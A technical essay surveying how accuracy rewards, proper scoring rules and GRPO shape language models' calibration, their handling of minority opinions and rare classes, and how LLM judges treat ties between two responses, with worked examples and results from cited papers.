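Researchers use "accuracy" for two scores with different properties. One is the expected reward of an answer drawn at random from the model's probabilities. When the outcome is $y$, this equals $p_y$, which statisticians call the linear score. The linear score is improper, and Gneiting and Raftery, citing Winkler (1969), note that it encourages forecasters to overstate the probabilities of the most likely outcomes.

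The zero-one score gives a point when the report's top answer is the one that occurs, and divides the point if several answers tie for the top. Gneiting and Raftery class it as proper but not strictly proper. If the true probabilities of answers A, B and C are q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the reports (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (1, 0, 0) and (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) all have an expected score of 0.6, the highest possible. As long as A has the highest reported probability, the probabilities reported for B and C don't affect the score.

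The table compares scores for an event with a true probability of 0.7. The reported probability is $p$, $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the Brier score is in its simplest form for yes-or-no events.

| Report | Brier, 1 − (p − y)² | Linear | Zero-one | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.70 | −0.61 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | −∞ |

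If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the expected Brier and log scores are highest for a forecast of 0.7, while the expected linear score keeps rising until the forecast reaches 1. Under the zero-one score, forecasts of 0.7 and 1 do equally well. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 1 does worse on average than a forecast of 0.5, even though the event happens seven times in ten.

A benchmark's sampling temperature determines which of the two scores it measures. Picking checkpoints by their accuracy at a temperature of 1 favours a model that always answers A over one that matches q, while grading top answers favours neither.

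The zero-one score is hard to train on directly because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. For example, raising B's probability from 0.05 to 0.30 doesn't change the score as long as A remains the most likely answer. Training on sampled answers does provide a gradient, which for this comment shifts probability towards A.

### What a proper score needs as input

No reward that depends only on one bare answer and the recorded outcome can do the job. Let $r(a,y)$ be any table of such rewards, with bonuses for rare answers if desired. The model's expected reward is

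$$\sum_a u_a \Big(\sum_y q_y\, r(a,y)\Big),$$

a weighted average of one fixed payoff per answer. Some single answer always does at least as well as any mixture. Paying 3 points for a correct B, for example, raises B's payoff to 0.9 against A's 0.6, and the best policy becomes always answering B.

A reward needs to see more of the distribution than that. The plainest way is for the model to write a probability down. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained models to compare two responses and state the chance that a judge would prefer the second one. Each training example carried a single vote. Even so, the reward 1 − (p − y)² is highest on average when the model states the share of votes, which it never sees. One vote per item is thus enough in principle to teach a distribution, provided that the model can learn from many similar items. (The votes in this case came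 from another language model playing a variety of personas, so the experiment doesn't test how well the method recovers human disagreement.)

Another option is to read the model's internal probabilities. Gao and colleagues take the next-token probabilities of the answer options after the model has finished its reasoning. This is easy for a multiple-choice question and much harder when the answer could be any sentence. Different chains of reasoning can also leave the model with different probabilities. Suppose the true split is 50:50, and half the chains end in certainty about A and half in certainty about B. The average of their probabilities matches the true split and has an expected Brier score of 0.5, but each chain alone has an expected score of 0. Someone who reads only one response sees false certainty, so Gao and colleagues score each chain separately.

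A sampled answer is also enough if the reward can include the model's probability for it. *SanSi* (2026), which studies a model that chooses among listed options, subtracts this probability, $u_k$ for answer $k$, from the usual reward of 1 or 0. Answer $k$ then earns $q_k - u_k$ on average. If the model's probabilities match $q$, every answer earns zero on average, which removes the pushes of +0.084, −0.048 and −0.036 that an accuracy reward would produce. If training treats the subtracted probability as a fixed number, the update follows the slope of the Brier score.

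The last possibility is a set of samples, which requires no access to probabilities at all. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) needed a way to evaluate a model that can produce text but can't report how likely the text was. The solution uses two independent samples, $x_1$ and $x_2$:

$$\mathbf{1}[x_1 = y] + \mathbf{1}[x_2 = y] - \mathbf{1}[x_1 = x_2].$$

Each bracket equals 1 if its equality holds and 0 otherwise. The chance that two samples agree is $\sum_k p_k^2$, so the average of the whole expression is the Brier score. A pair scores 1 if one or both samples are right, 0 if they give two different wrong answers, and −1 if they give the same wrong answer twice. On the comment, a matching model averages 0.46, while one that always answers "angry" averages 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.20.

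*Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2026) applies the continuous ranked probability score to a batch of sampled numerical answers. In the paper's example, the true value is 5 and the model answers 3, 4 and 8. Squared error would penalize the 8 most heavily. Under the continuous ranked probability score, the batch scores better with the 8 (−0.89) than without it (−1.25), because 3 and 4 are both below the true value and the 8 adds spread above it.

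Their formula includes each sample's zero distance from itself when it averages the spread, so with the 12 samples they use in training, the spread term gets on average 11/12 of the weight it has in the exact score. This shifts the optimum slightly towards more concentrated distributions. Averaging only over pairs of distinct samples, as *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* does in its training objective, removes this bias.

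### Limits of proper scores

A proper score can't give a forecaster information it lacks. A forecaster who says "30% chance of rain" every day is perfectly calibrated if it rains on 30% of days, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Brier suspected that some early complaints about the new score came from forecasters who were disappointed at how seldom they could predict rain with confidence. A language model has the same problem when it can't tell two kinds of comment apart. For the model in the earlier example, the best report is the pooled probabilities (0.35, 0.55, 0.10), which are wrong for every individual comment. But this report still gives A a probability of 0.35, whereas an accuracy reward would drive it to zero.

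A perfect forecast gets the best expected score under every proper scoring rule. Waghmare and Ziegel stress, however, that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose an answer is right 10% of the time, and one model gives it 1% while another gives it 25%. Under the yes-or-no form of the Brier score, their expected scores are 0.008 and 0.023 worse than that of a model that gives it 10%, so the model that nearly dropped the answer ranks higher. Under the log score, the gaps are 0.144 and 0.072, and the order reverses.

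The difference grows as answers get rarer. If a model takes an answer with a true probability of 1% and moves all of that probability to the leading answer, its expected Brier score falls by only 0.0002, while its expected log score falls to minus infinity. The Brier score therefore avoids the log score's infinities but offers very little incentive to keep a rare answer.

How much the choice of scoring rule matters in training is less clear. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, each with a different strictly proper score but otherwise the same settings. They left out the KL penalty and GRPO's division by the standard deviation to avoid distorting the incentive for honest reports. On 965 held-out questions, all five versions had better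 Brier scores than the untrained model. The log-trained version was the best calibrated, with an average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies of 0.043, compared with 0.057 for the Brier-trained version and 0.110 before training. The Brier-trained version was best at ranking events that happened above those that didn't.

The worst of the five scores concentrates its weight on probabilities near 0.5. It left the calibration gap at 0.095, barely better than no training, even though reporting true probabilities gives the best expected score under it, as under the others. The gaps between the leading versions are small, and most come from one training run per score. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the Brier and log runs with three random seeds, the small differences in overall performance varied with the seed. Li and colleagues got the opposite result on calibration, with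 the Brier reward giving a smaller gap than the log reward in both models they trained. It is hard to conclude from these two experiments that either score is better in general.

Another objection is that most questions in mathematics and programming have a fixed answer, so accuracy rewards and strictly proper scores have the same optimum for a model with unlimited capacity. The same can be true for matters of opinion. If a dataset records one annotator's label for each comment and training repeats the comments many times, a large enough model can memorize the labels and get the best proper score by being completely confident in each. A proper score therefore helps only when the model can't determine the answer, as will happen with new comments.

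Proper scores also offer little help when a question has several correct answers. If the key accepts all nine countries that border Germany, "France" is always right, and a calibrated model should assign it 100% confidence. That score doesn't depend on whether the model ever outputs "Luxembourg". The dataset could give "Luxembourg" a target probability only if it recorded which country each of many people named, and the model would then learn how often people name Luxembourg.

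## Minority opinions and rare classes

Minority opinions and rare classes can each occur without the other. Suppose ten people read two batches of 1,000 customer emails and label each email "yes" or "no" for whether it reports a safety defect. In the first batch, they split six to four on every email, with "yes" ahead on 500 emails and "no" ahead on the other 500, so every email has a minority opinion but neither class is rare. In the second batch, they all agree on every email and label 50 of them "yes", so "yes" is a rare class even though no email has a minority opinion.

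In the first batch, an accuracy reward suppresses the dissenting votes even if the model's estimate of how the readers will split is exact. In the second, it can suppress the rare class only where the model's prediction of whether an email reports a defect is uncertain. Better models should therefore suppress the rare class less often, but they would still suppress the dissenting votes.

### Predicting how people split

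In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues tested five models that they class as RLVR, each paired with a counterpart trained on human preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The models ranged from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers.

The RLHF models answered both with and without written reasoning, which makes three reasoning settings. Each model received prompts with and without five examples. It either stated the percentage of annotators who would say yes or guessed the most likely label ten times. That makes 3 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 60 settings, although the researchers skipped the repeated guesses for the largest models because of the cost.

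The five datasets cover hate speech, preferences between two chatbot replies, and whether a post expresses positive, negative or ambiguous emotion. Ni and colleagues took 1,000 random items and 200 contested ones from each dataset. On the contested items, between a third and a half of the annotators gave the minority label.

The study used two measures of how well a model predicts disagreement among annotators. If a share $p$ of annotators say yes, the variance of their labels is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at an even split. Variance correlation measures whether the model predicts higher variance on items where annotators' labels vary more. It can't detect when a model predicts 20% and the actual share is 80%, because both have the same variance. Distributional alignment is the average gap between the predicted and actual shares, so lower is better.

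On contested items, the RLVR model had the smaller gap in 9 of 50 comparisons (18%). On random items, it had the smaller gap in 62% of comparisons and the better variance correlation in 40%. All these comparisons use stated percentages.

The 18% is weaker evidence against RLVR than it seems because the RLVR model had to beat the better of the RLHF model's two results, with and without written reasoning. If all three were equally good, it would do so a third of the time. In the model-by-model results, the RLVR models beat RLHF models without written reasoning about half the time and those with it about a fifth of the time, so written reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem.

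A more serious problem is that four of the five "RLVR" models are distilled models, which learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's written output rather than through RLVR. The exception is DeepSeek-R1 itself, which won 5 of 10 comparisons against its RLHF counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, two of them by 0.001. The distilled models won 4 of 40. The smallest RLHF model is also a poor control, because it comes from the Tulu 3 family, whose training includes RLVR. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of an accuracy reward.

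Hedging also scores well on the contested items. A model that always answered "50%" would never be off by more than 17 percentage points, while all three reasoning settings were off by an average of 19 to 29 points. When Ni and colleagues examined 40 posts on which R1 and V3 disagreed most, V3 usually predicted the more even split. Predicting a more even split reduces error on contested items but increases it on items where people mostly agree, which fits the reversal between the two samples.

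An accuracy reward acts directly on a model's answers and only indirectly on its estimates of what other people would say. The repeated guesses are closer to those answers, and they don't show the same deficit. Without examples in the prompt, the distilled 70-billion-parameter model came closer to the human split than its RLHF counterpart on four of five datasets. All the models did badly on this test, but the prompt itself told them to maximize by asking for the most likely label.

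*PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) avoids the distillation problem by comparing copies of the same model trained in different ways. It measured how consistently each copy could play an assigned character. The score was 3.19 before training, 3.06 after RLVR on mathematics and 2.53 after training to imitate reference solutions. Adding varied characters to the RLVR prompts while keeping the same reward raised the score to 3.41. Playing a character isn't the same as representing a minority view, but the result suggests that the choice of training prompts can matter more than the reward.

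Newer models still show a gap between predicting the most common answer and predicting the spread of answers. *Posterior Twins* (Das, 2026), a paper from a company that sells behavioural simulations, tested models on 226 items from studies of human behaviour. GPT-5.5 came closer than GPT-5.4 to the most common human response (a score of 0.762 against 0.749), but its distribution of responses was further from the human one (a distance of 3.99 against 2.59).

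Training on the proportions of annotators who gave each answer works better. Ni and colleagues trained ModernBERT, a small text classifier, to minimize the squared error between its prediction and the share of annotators who said yes. With at most 2,000 training items per task, it beat the best language model on contested items in four of the five datasets. DVR, a reward for survey simulation, also scores a whole distribution of answers.

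### Training a separate model for each person

An accuracy reward can teach a model a minority opinion if the answer key comes from someone who holds it. In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each of 18 Swiss candidates, 6 German parties and 21 American survey respondents, without a KL penalty. Each model earned 1 point when its answer to a policy question matched that person's or party's answer. It could earn up to 1 more for following the required format, and it lost points when its reasoning was longer or shorter than a set length.

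They measured performance on new questions with macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall for one class, and macro-F1 averages it across classes, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one. Adding GRPO after imitation training raised macro-F1 in eight of nine combinations of base model and dataset. With Magistral 24B on the Swiss data, for example, it rose from 67.6% to 70.7%. (The GRPO versions also had more training, so the reward may not explain the whole gain.)

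This is compatible with poor prediction of disagreement, because Ni and colleagues asked one model to describe the whole group, whereas Berdoz and colleagues asked each model to answer for one member. In the earlier example, eight people call a post offensive and two call it hateful. A single model trained on all ten labels gets the most reward by always answering "offensive". With a separate model for each person, two of the ten models get their reward by answering "hateful", so the group of models can reproduce the eight-to-two split.

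Using a separate model for each person does not remove this pressure when the model's prediction of that person's answer is uncertain. The American respondents could answer "neutral", and the Llama models had their worst recall on that class. Models were less accurate for people who gave neutral answers more often (correlation −0.68).

For Llama 3.1 8B, adding GRPO raised accuracy on the American data only from 58.8% to 59.2%, while macro-F1 fell from 42.8% to 40.7%. When questions with neutral answers are excluded, accuracy rose from 62.5% to 71.4%, so the models almost certainly got worse at the neutral ones. Magistral 24B's accuracy, by contrast, rose by 9.5 points with neutral answers included and by 7.3 without them, which suggests it improved most on the neutral answers.

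The Swiss models also moved towards the political centre. On average, models of right-wing candidates ended up to the left of the candidates themselves, and models of left-wing and centrist candidates ended up to the right. A parliament simulated with these models would therefore understate the disagreement between its members.

### Where accuracy draws the line on a rare class

In the second batch of emails, 50 of the 1,000 report a defect. A model that always answers "no" is 95% accurate but misses all 50 defect reports. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the recall on each class, is 50%, because it gets every "no" right and every "yes" wrong.

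Suppose a model gives an email a probability $\pi$ of reporting a defect. Under an accuracy reward, "yes" earns $\pi$ on average and "no" earns $1-\pi$, so the model should flag the email only if $\pi$ is above 0.5. Under balanced accuracy, each defect caught counts for 1/50 of the recall on its class, while each ordinary email left alone counts for only 1/950. The model should therefore flag the email if

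$$\frac{\pi}{50} > \frac{1-\pi}{950},$$

which means whenever $\pi$ is above 0.05. That is the overall rate of defects, so the model flags every email that looks more suspicious than average.

A class-weighted reward produces the same rule if it gives 19 for a correct "yes", 1 for a correct "no" and 0 for any wrong answer. The average reward is then $19\pi$ for flagging and $1-\pi$ for not flagging, and the two are equal at $\pi = 0.05$.

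The lower threshold creates many false alarms. Suppose the model accurately estimates that 20 emails each have a 90% chance of reporting a defect, 180 have a 10% chance and 800 have a 1.75% chance. The first two groups then contain 18 defect reports each, and the last contains 14.

| Rule | Emails flagged | Defects caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flag | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95.0% | 50.0% |
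| Flag above 0.5 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 96.6% | 67.9% |
| Flag above 0.05 | 200 | 36 | 164 | 82.2% | 77.4% |

The class-weighted rule catches twice as many defects but raises nine false alarms for each extra one it catches. That may be worthwhile if a defect makes the product dangerous, but not if it is only a loose button. The weight of 19 depends only on the class frequencies, not on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a defect is four times as bad as a false alarm, a weight of 4 is better and puts the threshold at 0.2.

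*Misaligned by Design* (2025) treats class weights as a special case of weighting errors by how serious they are. With more than two classes, class weights alone aren't enough, because the seriousness of an error can depend on which wrong answer the model gives. For example, mistaking a fire hazard for a billing query is worse than mistaking it for an electrical fault.

Class weights also don't restore the model's probabilities. If an email has a 30% chance of reporting a defect, the model learns to answer with a firm "no" under the accuracy reward and a firm "yes" under the weighted one. A model trained with a strictly proper score could output 30% and let whoever handles the emails choose the threshold.

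### How GRPO can cancel class weights

A class-weighted reward can have no effect under standard GRPO. All the responses in a group answer the same question, so they share the same answer key. If the key is "yes", the weight multiplies every reward in the group by 19. It also multiplies the standard deviation by 19, so the weight cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight responses are correct, each of the two gets an advantage of +1.73 whether the reward for a correct answer is 1 or 19.

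Developers can avoid this by leaving out the division, by applying the weight after dividing, or by showing the model more examples of the rare class. If half of each training batch consists of defect reports, each report appears 19 times as often as an ordinary email, which again puts the threshold at 0.05.

Rare classes have another problem under GRPO. If a model flags a defect report only 1% of the time, a group of eight responses has about an 8% chance of containing at least one flag. The other 92% of the time, all eight responses are wrong and the model learns nothing from that report. Once the model has almost stopped flagging, further training on the same examples does little to bring the rare answer back.

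### Experiments with imbalanced classes

There is little direct evidence on language models. The clearest comes from *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, in which Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict from discharge notes whether a patient would return to hospital. About 22% of patients did. The model first learned from a larger model's written reasoning, with extra copies of examples from the rare class. They then trained it using GRPO with a reward of +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, either with or without equal numbers from each class in a batch.

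Without balancing, the model predicted readmission for only 6% of patients. The other figures in this table are approximate, calculated from the published macro-F1, balanced accuracy and prediction rates for 1,000 test patients.

| Version | Macro-F1 | Patients flagged | Recall, readmitted | Recall, not readmitted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 0.620 | 24% | 43% | 82% | 73% |
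| GRPO without balancing | 0.586 | 6% | 18% | 97% | 80% |
| GRPO with balancing | 0.652 | 18% | 40% | 89% | 78% |

Unbalanced training raised accuracy, which the model was rewarded for, but more than halved recall on readmitted patients. Balanced training kept most of the original recall and reduced false alarms. However, its accuracy was no higher than that of predicting "not readmitted" for everyone.

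Rarity alone didn't cause the collapse. On a set of legal contracts whose rarest class made up 11% of the examples, removing the balancing slightly raised macro-F1, from 0.851 to 0.857. On decisions about conference papers, where the smaller class made up 37%, removing it made almost no difference. The model was much better at these two tasks than at predicting readmission. That fits the threshold argument, since a model rewarded for accuracy still predicts a rare class if it can often give that class a probability above 0.5.

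Reweighting also helped in *LaSeR* (2025), which trained a model to judge its own answers while it learned to solve problems. Weighting the classes in the training loss reduced the bias towards the more common verdict and kept reasoning accuracy high. *DISCO Balances the Scales* (2025) adjusts GRPO for a different imbalance, in which some subjects are rare in the training data. A rare subject can have any mix of correct answers, so it isn't a minority class in the sense used here.

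A model can learn to abandon a class even when it isn't rare. In *VULPO*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to find security flaws in code, using equal numbers of vulnerable functions and their repaired versions. When the reward required the model to name the correct type of flaw, it learned to call every function safe. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to a function being vulnerable, but has only a 50% chance of naming the right type if it is. Naming a type earns an average reward of 0.3 and answering "safe" earns 0.4, so the reward favors "safe" even though the function is more likely to be vulnerable.

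Li, Yu and colleagues' remedy gives more weight to vulnerable functions and leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would cancel the weight. They note that the right weight depends on the task's difficulty and the model's initial bias, so class counts alone can't determine it.

The opposite bias can also occur. In *Graph Is the Verifier*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the same kind of task and rewarded only its verdict. The model drifted towards answering "vulnerable". It flagged both the vulnerable and the repaired version in 31.7% of pairs, compared with 19.0% when the reward also covered the evidence it cited and the type of flaw.

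Real code contains far more safe functions than vulnerable ones, so a model that performs acceptably on matched pairs can produce too many false alarms in practice. Li, Zhang and colleagues also tested their models with eight safe functions for every vulnerable one. The version trained only by imitation had an F1 of 0.197 on the vulnerable class, about the same as the 0.20 from flagging every function. Reinforcement learning with the broader reward raised the F1 to 0.275.

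## Ties between two options

A model that compares two responses can prefer either one or call a tie. Ties are usually a minority of the labels, so an accuracy reward discourages them much as it discourages any rare class. When one response is better, calling a tie is a milder mistake than picking the worse one, but an accuracy reward scores both mistakes 0.

Developers use language models as judges to rank other models, pick the best of several responses and supply training rewards. A pairwise judge reads a question with two responses and outputs a verdict such as "A", "B" or "tie". One prompt in *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) offers five verdicts by separating "slightly" from "significantly" better. A pointwise judge scores each response on its own, and a program compares the scores. Pairwise judges often have position bias: they favour a response because it comes first or second. Evaluators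 therefore commonly run each comparison in both orders.

### Equal responses, divided readers and unsure judges

A tie can mean at least three things. Two translations may be equally good, in which case it doesn't matter which one a system picks. Readers may be evenly divided, with half strongly preferring a short reply and half a detailed one. Either choice then ignores half of them, so it is more useful to report the split. Or one of two proofs may contain an error that the judge can't find. That judge needs more time or expertise, and a better judge would choose the other proof.

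One label often covers several of these situations. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people and models compare copies of a chatbot's answer that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. They told the models to choose "tie" both when the versions were equally good and when the model was uncertain. A judge trained to state preference probabilities has a similar problem, since "50%" could describe any of the three situations.

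Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two anonymous models, has separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad", according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that draws made up 30–40% of the votes in three datasets from the site. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, while the gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference. A draw therefore seems to reflect the question more than the models' relative ability, although another model, GPT-4.1, rated the questions' difficulty and objectivity.

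Model judges seem not to detect when annotators disagree about which option is better. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that the judges picked a winner about as often when annotators were split on a pair as when they agreed.

### When "tie" is the best verdict

Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.40 to A being better, 0.35 to a tie and 0.25 to B being better. Under an accuracy reward, the judge does best by choosing the most probable verdict, which is A. "Tie" can be the best verdict only if its probability is at least one third.

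Now suppose that naming the wrong winner costs 2, while missing a tie or calling one wrongly costs 1. The expected costs are:

- A: 2 × 0.25 + 0.35 = 0.85
- Tie: 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65
- B: 2 × 0.40 + 0.35 = 1.15

The best verdict is now "tie". Under these penalties, the verdicts are like points on a line from A through "tie" to B, and the median has the lowest expected distance, so "tie" is best whenever neither A nor B has a probability above one half. With these beliefs, "tie" beats A whenever a reversal is penalized more than 1.2 times as heavily as a missed tie, so the result doesn't require the penalty to be exactly double.

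The same rule can recommend "tie" when a real tie is very unlikely. If the probabilities of A winning, a tie and B winning are 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49, the average penalty is 0.98 for "tie" and 1.00 for either winner. The verdict then reflects doubt about which response is better, rather than equal quality. It is also useless to a system that has to send one response to a user. The system would have to break the tie at random, and under the original beliefs it does better by sending A.

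Some benchmarks give partial credit for a tie. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) used pairs that all had a winner and scored 1 for the right winner, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for the wrong winner. They point out that this measure favours naming a winner whenever the judge is more than 50% confident. For example, a judge that is 51% sure of A has an expected score of 0.51 for naming A and 0.5 for calling a tie.

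### Allowing ties and modelling them

Forcing a judge to pick a winner can expose its position bias. In *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) showed four models 336 pairs of Chinese-to-English translations that people had called ties, with each pair in both orders. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had to choose, it picked the first translation 385 times and the second 287 times, a bias of 14.6%. When it could call a tie, it did so 253 times, and picked the first translation 220 times and the second 199 times. The paper reports the remaining bias as 3.1%, which is the 21-vote difference as a share of all 672 votes. The paper's stated formula leaves out ties, which would make the bias 5.0%.

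The bias of a second model, Qwen3-Next-80B, fell from 8.0% to 0.6%, but the model called only 32 ties, too few to explain the whole drop. The other two models started with almost no bias. Allowing ties didn't make Gemini agree with people, since it still named a winner in 62% of its votes on these pairs.

How often a judge calls a tie can depend heavily on the prompt. Across three wordings, Gemini's tie rate on the same pairs was 12.4%, 21.3% and 37.6%. The prompt with the lowest rate allowed a tie only when the translations had the same accuracy and fluency, while the one with the highest rate called for a tie when they were indistinguishable in quality. The prompts also differed in other ways. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate varied much less, from 28.9% to 32.6%.

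Since a vote for "tie" means different things from different judges, Dadkhahi and colleagues use labelled examples to learn how to interpret the votes. The judge votes $n$ times on a pair, half of them in each order, giving $c_A$ votes for A, $c_T$ for a tie and $c_B$ for B. Two quantities summarize the votes:

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{c_A+1}{c_B+1}, \qquad t = \ln\frac{c_T+1}{n+1}.$$

The first measures A's lead over B, and the second rises with the share of tie votes. The model then assigns probabilities in the proportions

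$$\text{A}: e^{\beta s}, \qquad \text{tie}: e^{\eta_0+\gamma t}, \qquad \text{B}: e^{-\beta s}.$$

This adapts Davidson's 1970 extension of the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, to allow ties. Here β (unrelated to the β in the KL penalty) is the weight on a lead, η₀ sets the model's overall tendency to predict ties, and γ is the weight on the judge's own tie votes. Dadkhahi and colleagues fit these three parameters on 5% of the labelled pairs, typically 50 to 100, by minimizing the ranked probability score, a strictly proper score for ordered outcomes. They then choose the verdict with the lowest expected cost, with the same costs of 2 and 1 as above.

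If a judge casts six votes for A, two for a tie and four for B, majority voting picks A. The tie model also picks A with the average parameters fitted to the Chinese–English translations, giving probabilities of 0.52 for A, 0.09 for a tie and 0.39 for B. With the average parameters fitted to a set of mathematics answers, it gives a tie a probability of 0.97. Half of the mathematics pairs were ties, but the judge voted for a winner too often, so the fitted model treats a split vote as strong evidence of a tie.

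The table shows the average cost per pair on four of the eight tasks, with 12 votes from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Always answering "tie" is a useful baseline because its cost is 1 on each pair that has a winner.

| Task | Pairs that are ties | Always "tie" | Majority vote | Tie model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | 53% | 0.467 | 0.647 | 0.451 |
| Mathematics | 50% | 0.502 | 0.384 | 0.285 |
| English–German translation | 24% | 0.763 | 0.648 | 0.588 |
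| Chinese–English translation | 18% | 0.817 | 0.527 | 0.497 |

The tie model beat majority voting on all eight tasks, though it had labelled examples from each task and majority voting had none. On factual answers, majority voting did worse than always answering "tie", and the tie model did only slightly better. Majority voting called a tie on about 6% of the factual pairs. The tie model found 75% of the real ties but also called a tie on 63% of the pairs that had a winner.

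The answer key for factual answers is also open to question. Dadkhahi and colleagues created ties by pairing two acceptable or two unacceptable responses, so a judge would lose points for preferring a small factual error to a large one.

On the Chinese–English translations, majority voting had the opposite problem and predicted ties for about 49% of pairs, when only 18% were ties. The prompt for that task made "same" the default verdict. With a different prompt, the same judge predicted too few ties on the same data, so its bias for or against ties isn't a fixed property of the model.

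### Ties that come from coarse scores

When a pointwise judge gives two responses the same score, it may still be able to tell which is better. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) studied best-of-n selection, in which a system generates several responses and keeps the one that a judge rates highest. The judge, GPT-5, could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. On 7,000 pairs of responses, its scores tied 59.8% of the time. When Landesberg asked the same model to choose A, B or a tie for each of the same pairs, it chose a tie for only 3.9%.

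The reference ratings favoured one response in 3,662 of the pairs with tied scores. With the pairwise prompt, the judge picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs, with 78.5% accuracy. Accuracy was 66.3% when the reference ratings were close and 94.1% when they were far apart. The judge could therefore detect a difference in most of these pairs, even though their scores were tied.

Landesberg's totals imply that about 520 pairs tied on both the judge's scores and the reference ratings, and that the judge still named a winner in at least 60% of them when given the pairwise prompt. Pairwise judging also did worse than scoring in a stricter test of choosing the best of four responses.

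Wang and colleagues found a related loss of information when a judge's probabilities are reduced to its most probable score. Suppose a judge gives each of two essays a 70% chance of deserving a 7, but gives the first a 30% chance of deserving an 8 and the second a 30% chance of deserving a 6. The most probable scores tie, while the means are 7.3 and 6.7. On a nine-point scale, comparing the most probable scores produced ties on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama 3.1 8B, although every pair had a preferred response. Comparing the means picked the preferred response on about 70% of those ties. Moving to a 99-point scale raised GPT-4o's tie rate to 20%. Accuracy rewards have the opposite effect on ties, because keeping only the most probable verdict tends to remove them.

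*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) also found frequent ties. Among output pairs with a measurable quality gap, the judge gave both outputs the same score in 42.2% of pairs in one dataset and 23.6% in another. *IRPM* (2026) reduced a scoring judge's tie rate from 8.2% to 0.47% by averaging eight scores for each response. Ties matter in GRPO because it learns nothing from a group whose responses all receive the same reward. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found fewer tied rewards in all eight of its settings when the judge gave scores from 0 to 10 instead of true-or-false verdicts.

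Some answers with tied scores still tie when compared directly. *ConRub-Med* (2026) ran a pairwise judge, in both orders, on pairs of medical answers from groups with identical rewards. Of the 3,388 pairs, the judge rated 2,923 the same, changed its verdict with the order on 314, and picked a usable winner in only 120. Researchers therefore need to check whether tied scores hide a preference for each task and judge.

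### Judges with only two verdicts

Many developers train judges that can't call a tie. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), Hong, Yu and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with a reward for the correct verdict as the dominant way to train model judges. They note that a verdict can be a tie, but their own judges answer only A or B, and they removed from the training data every pair that annotators had rated equal.

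In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge on 22,000 pairs of responses, labelling the one meant to be better in each pair. For 17,000 chat requests, a model wrote the worse response by answering an altered version of the request. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse response had a wrong final answer. The judge received an accuracy reward when its verdict matched the label. One variant of J1 scores each response separately, so it can produce a tie, but a tie never matches the label.

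J1 also uses a reward that the judge earns only if it is right in both orders. This discourages position bias without a tie option, but when the judge can't tell which response is better, the reward favours a consistent guess, which is hard to distinguish from a real preference. A judge that guesses afresh each time is right in both orders 25% of the time. If length is unrelated to quality, a judge that follows an arbitrary rule, such as always preferring the longer response, is right in both 50% of the time.

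Both projects exclude ties through their list of verdicts and choice of data, before the accuracy reward has any effect. A judge with the beliefs in the worked example would have to answer A or B under any reward. Forcing a choice is reasonable when a system needs to pick one response, but the same judge will also declare winners between equally good models on a leaderboard.

### Whether accuracy training reduces tie verdicts

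No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether accuracy training makes judges call fewer ties. A good test would take a model that can answer "A", "B" or "tie" and train it with an accuracy reward on data that includes ties. It would then compare how often the model calls a tie before and after training, separately for tied pairs and for pairs with a winner.

That separation matters because a lower tie rate can be an improvement. *Euston* (2026) reports on a model trained to check mathematical statements, using 200 pairs in which one statement contained a deliberate error. The model gave both statements the same verdict on 79% of pairs before training and 59% after. When its verdicts differed, it identified the faulty statement 40.5% of the time before training and 84.1% after.

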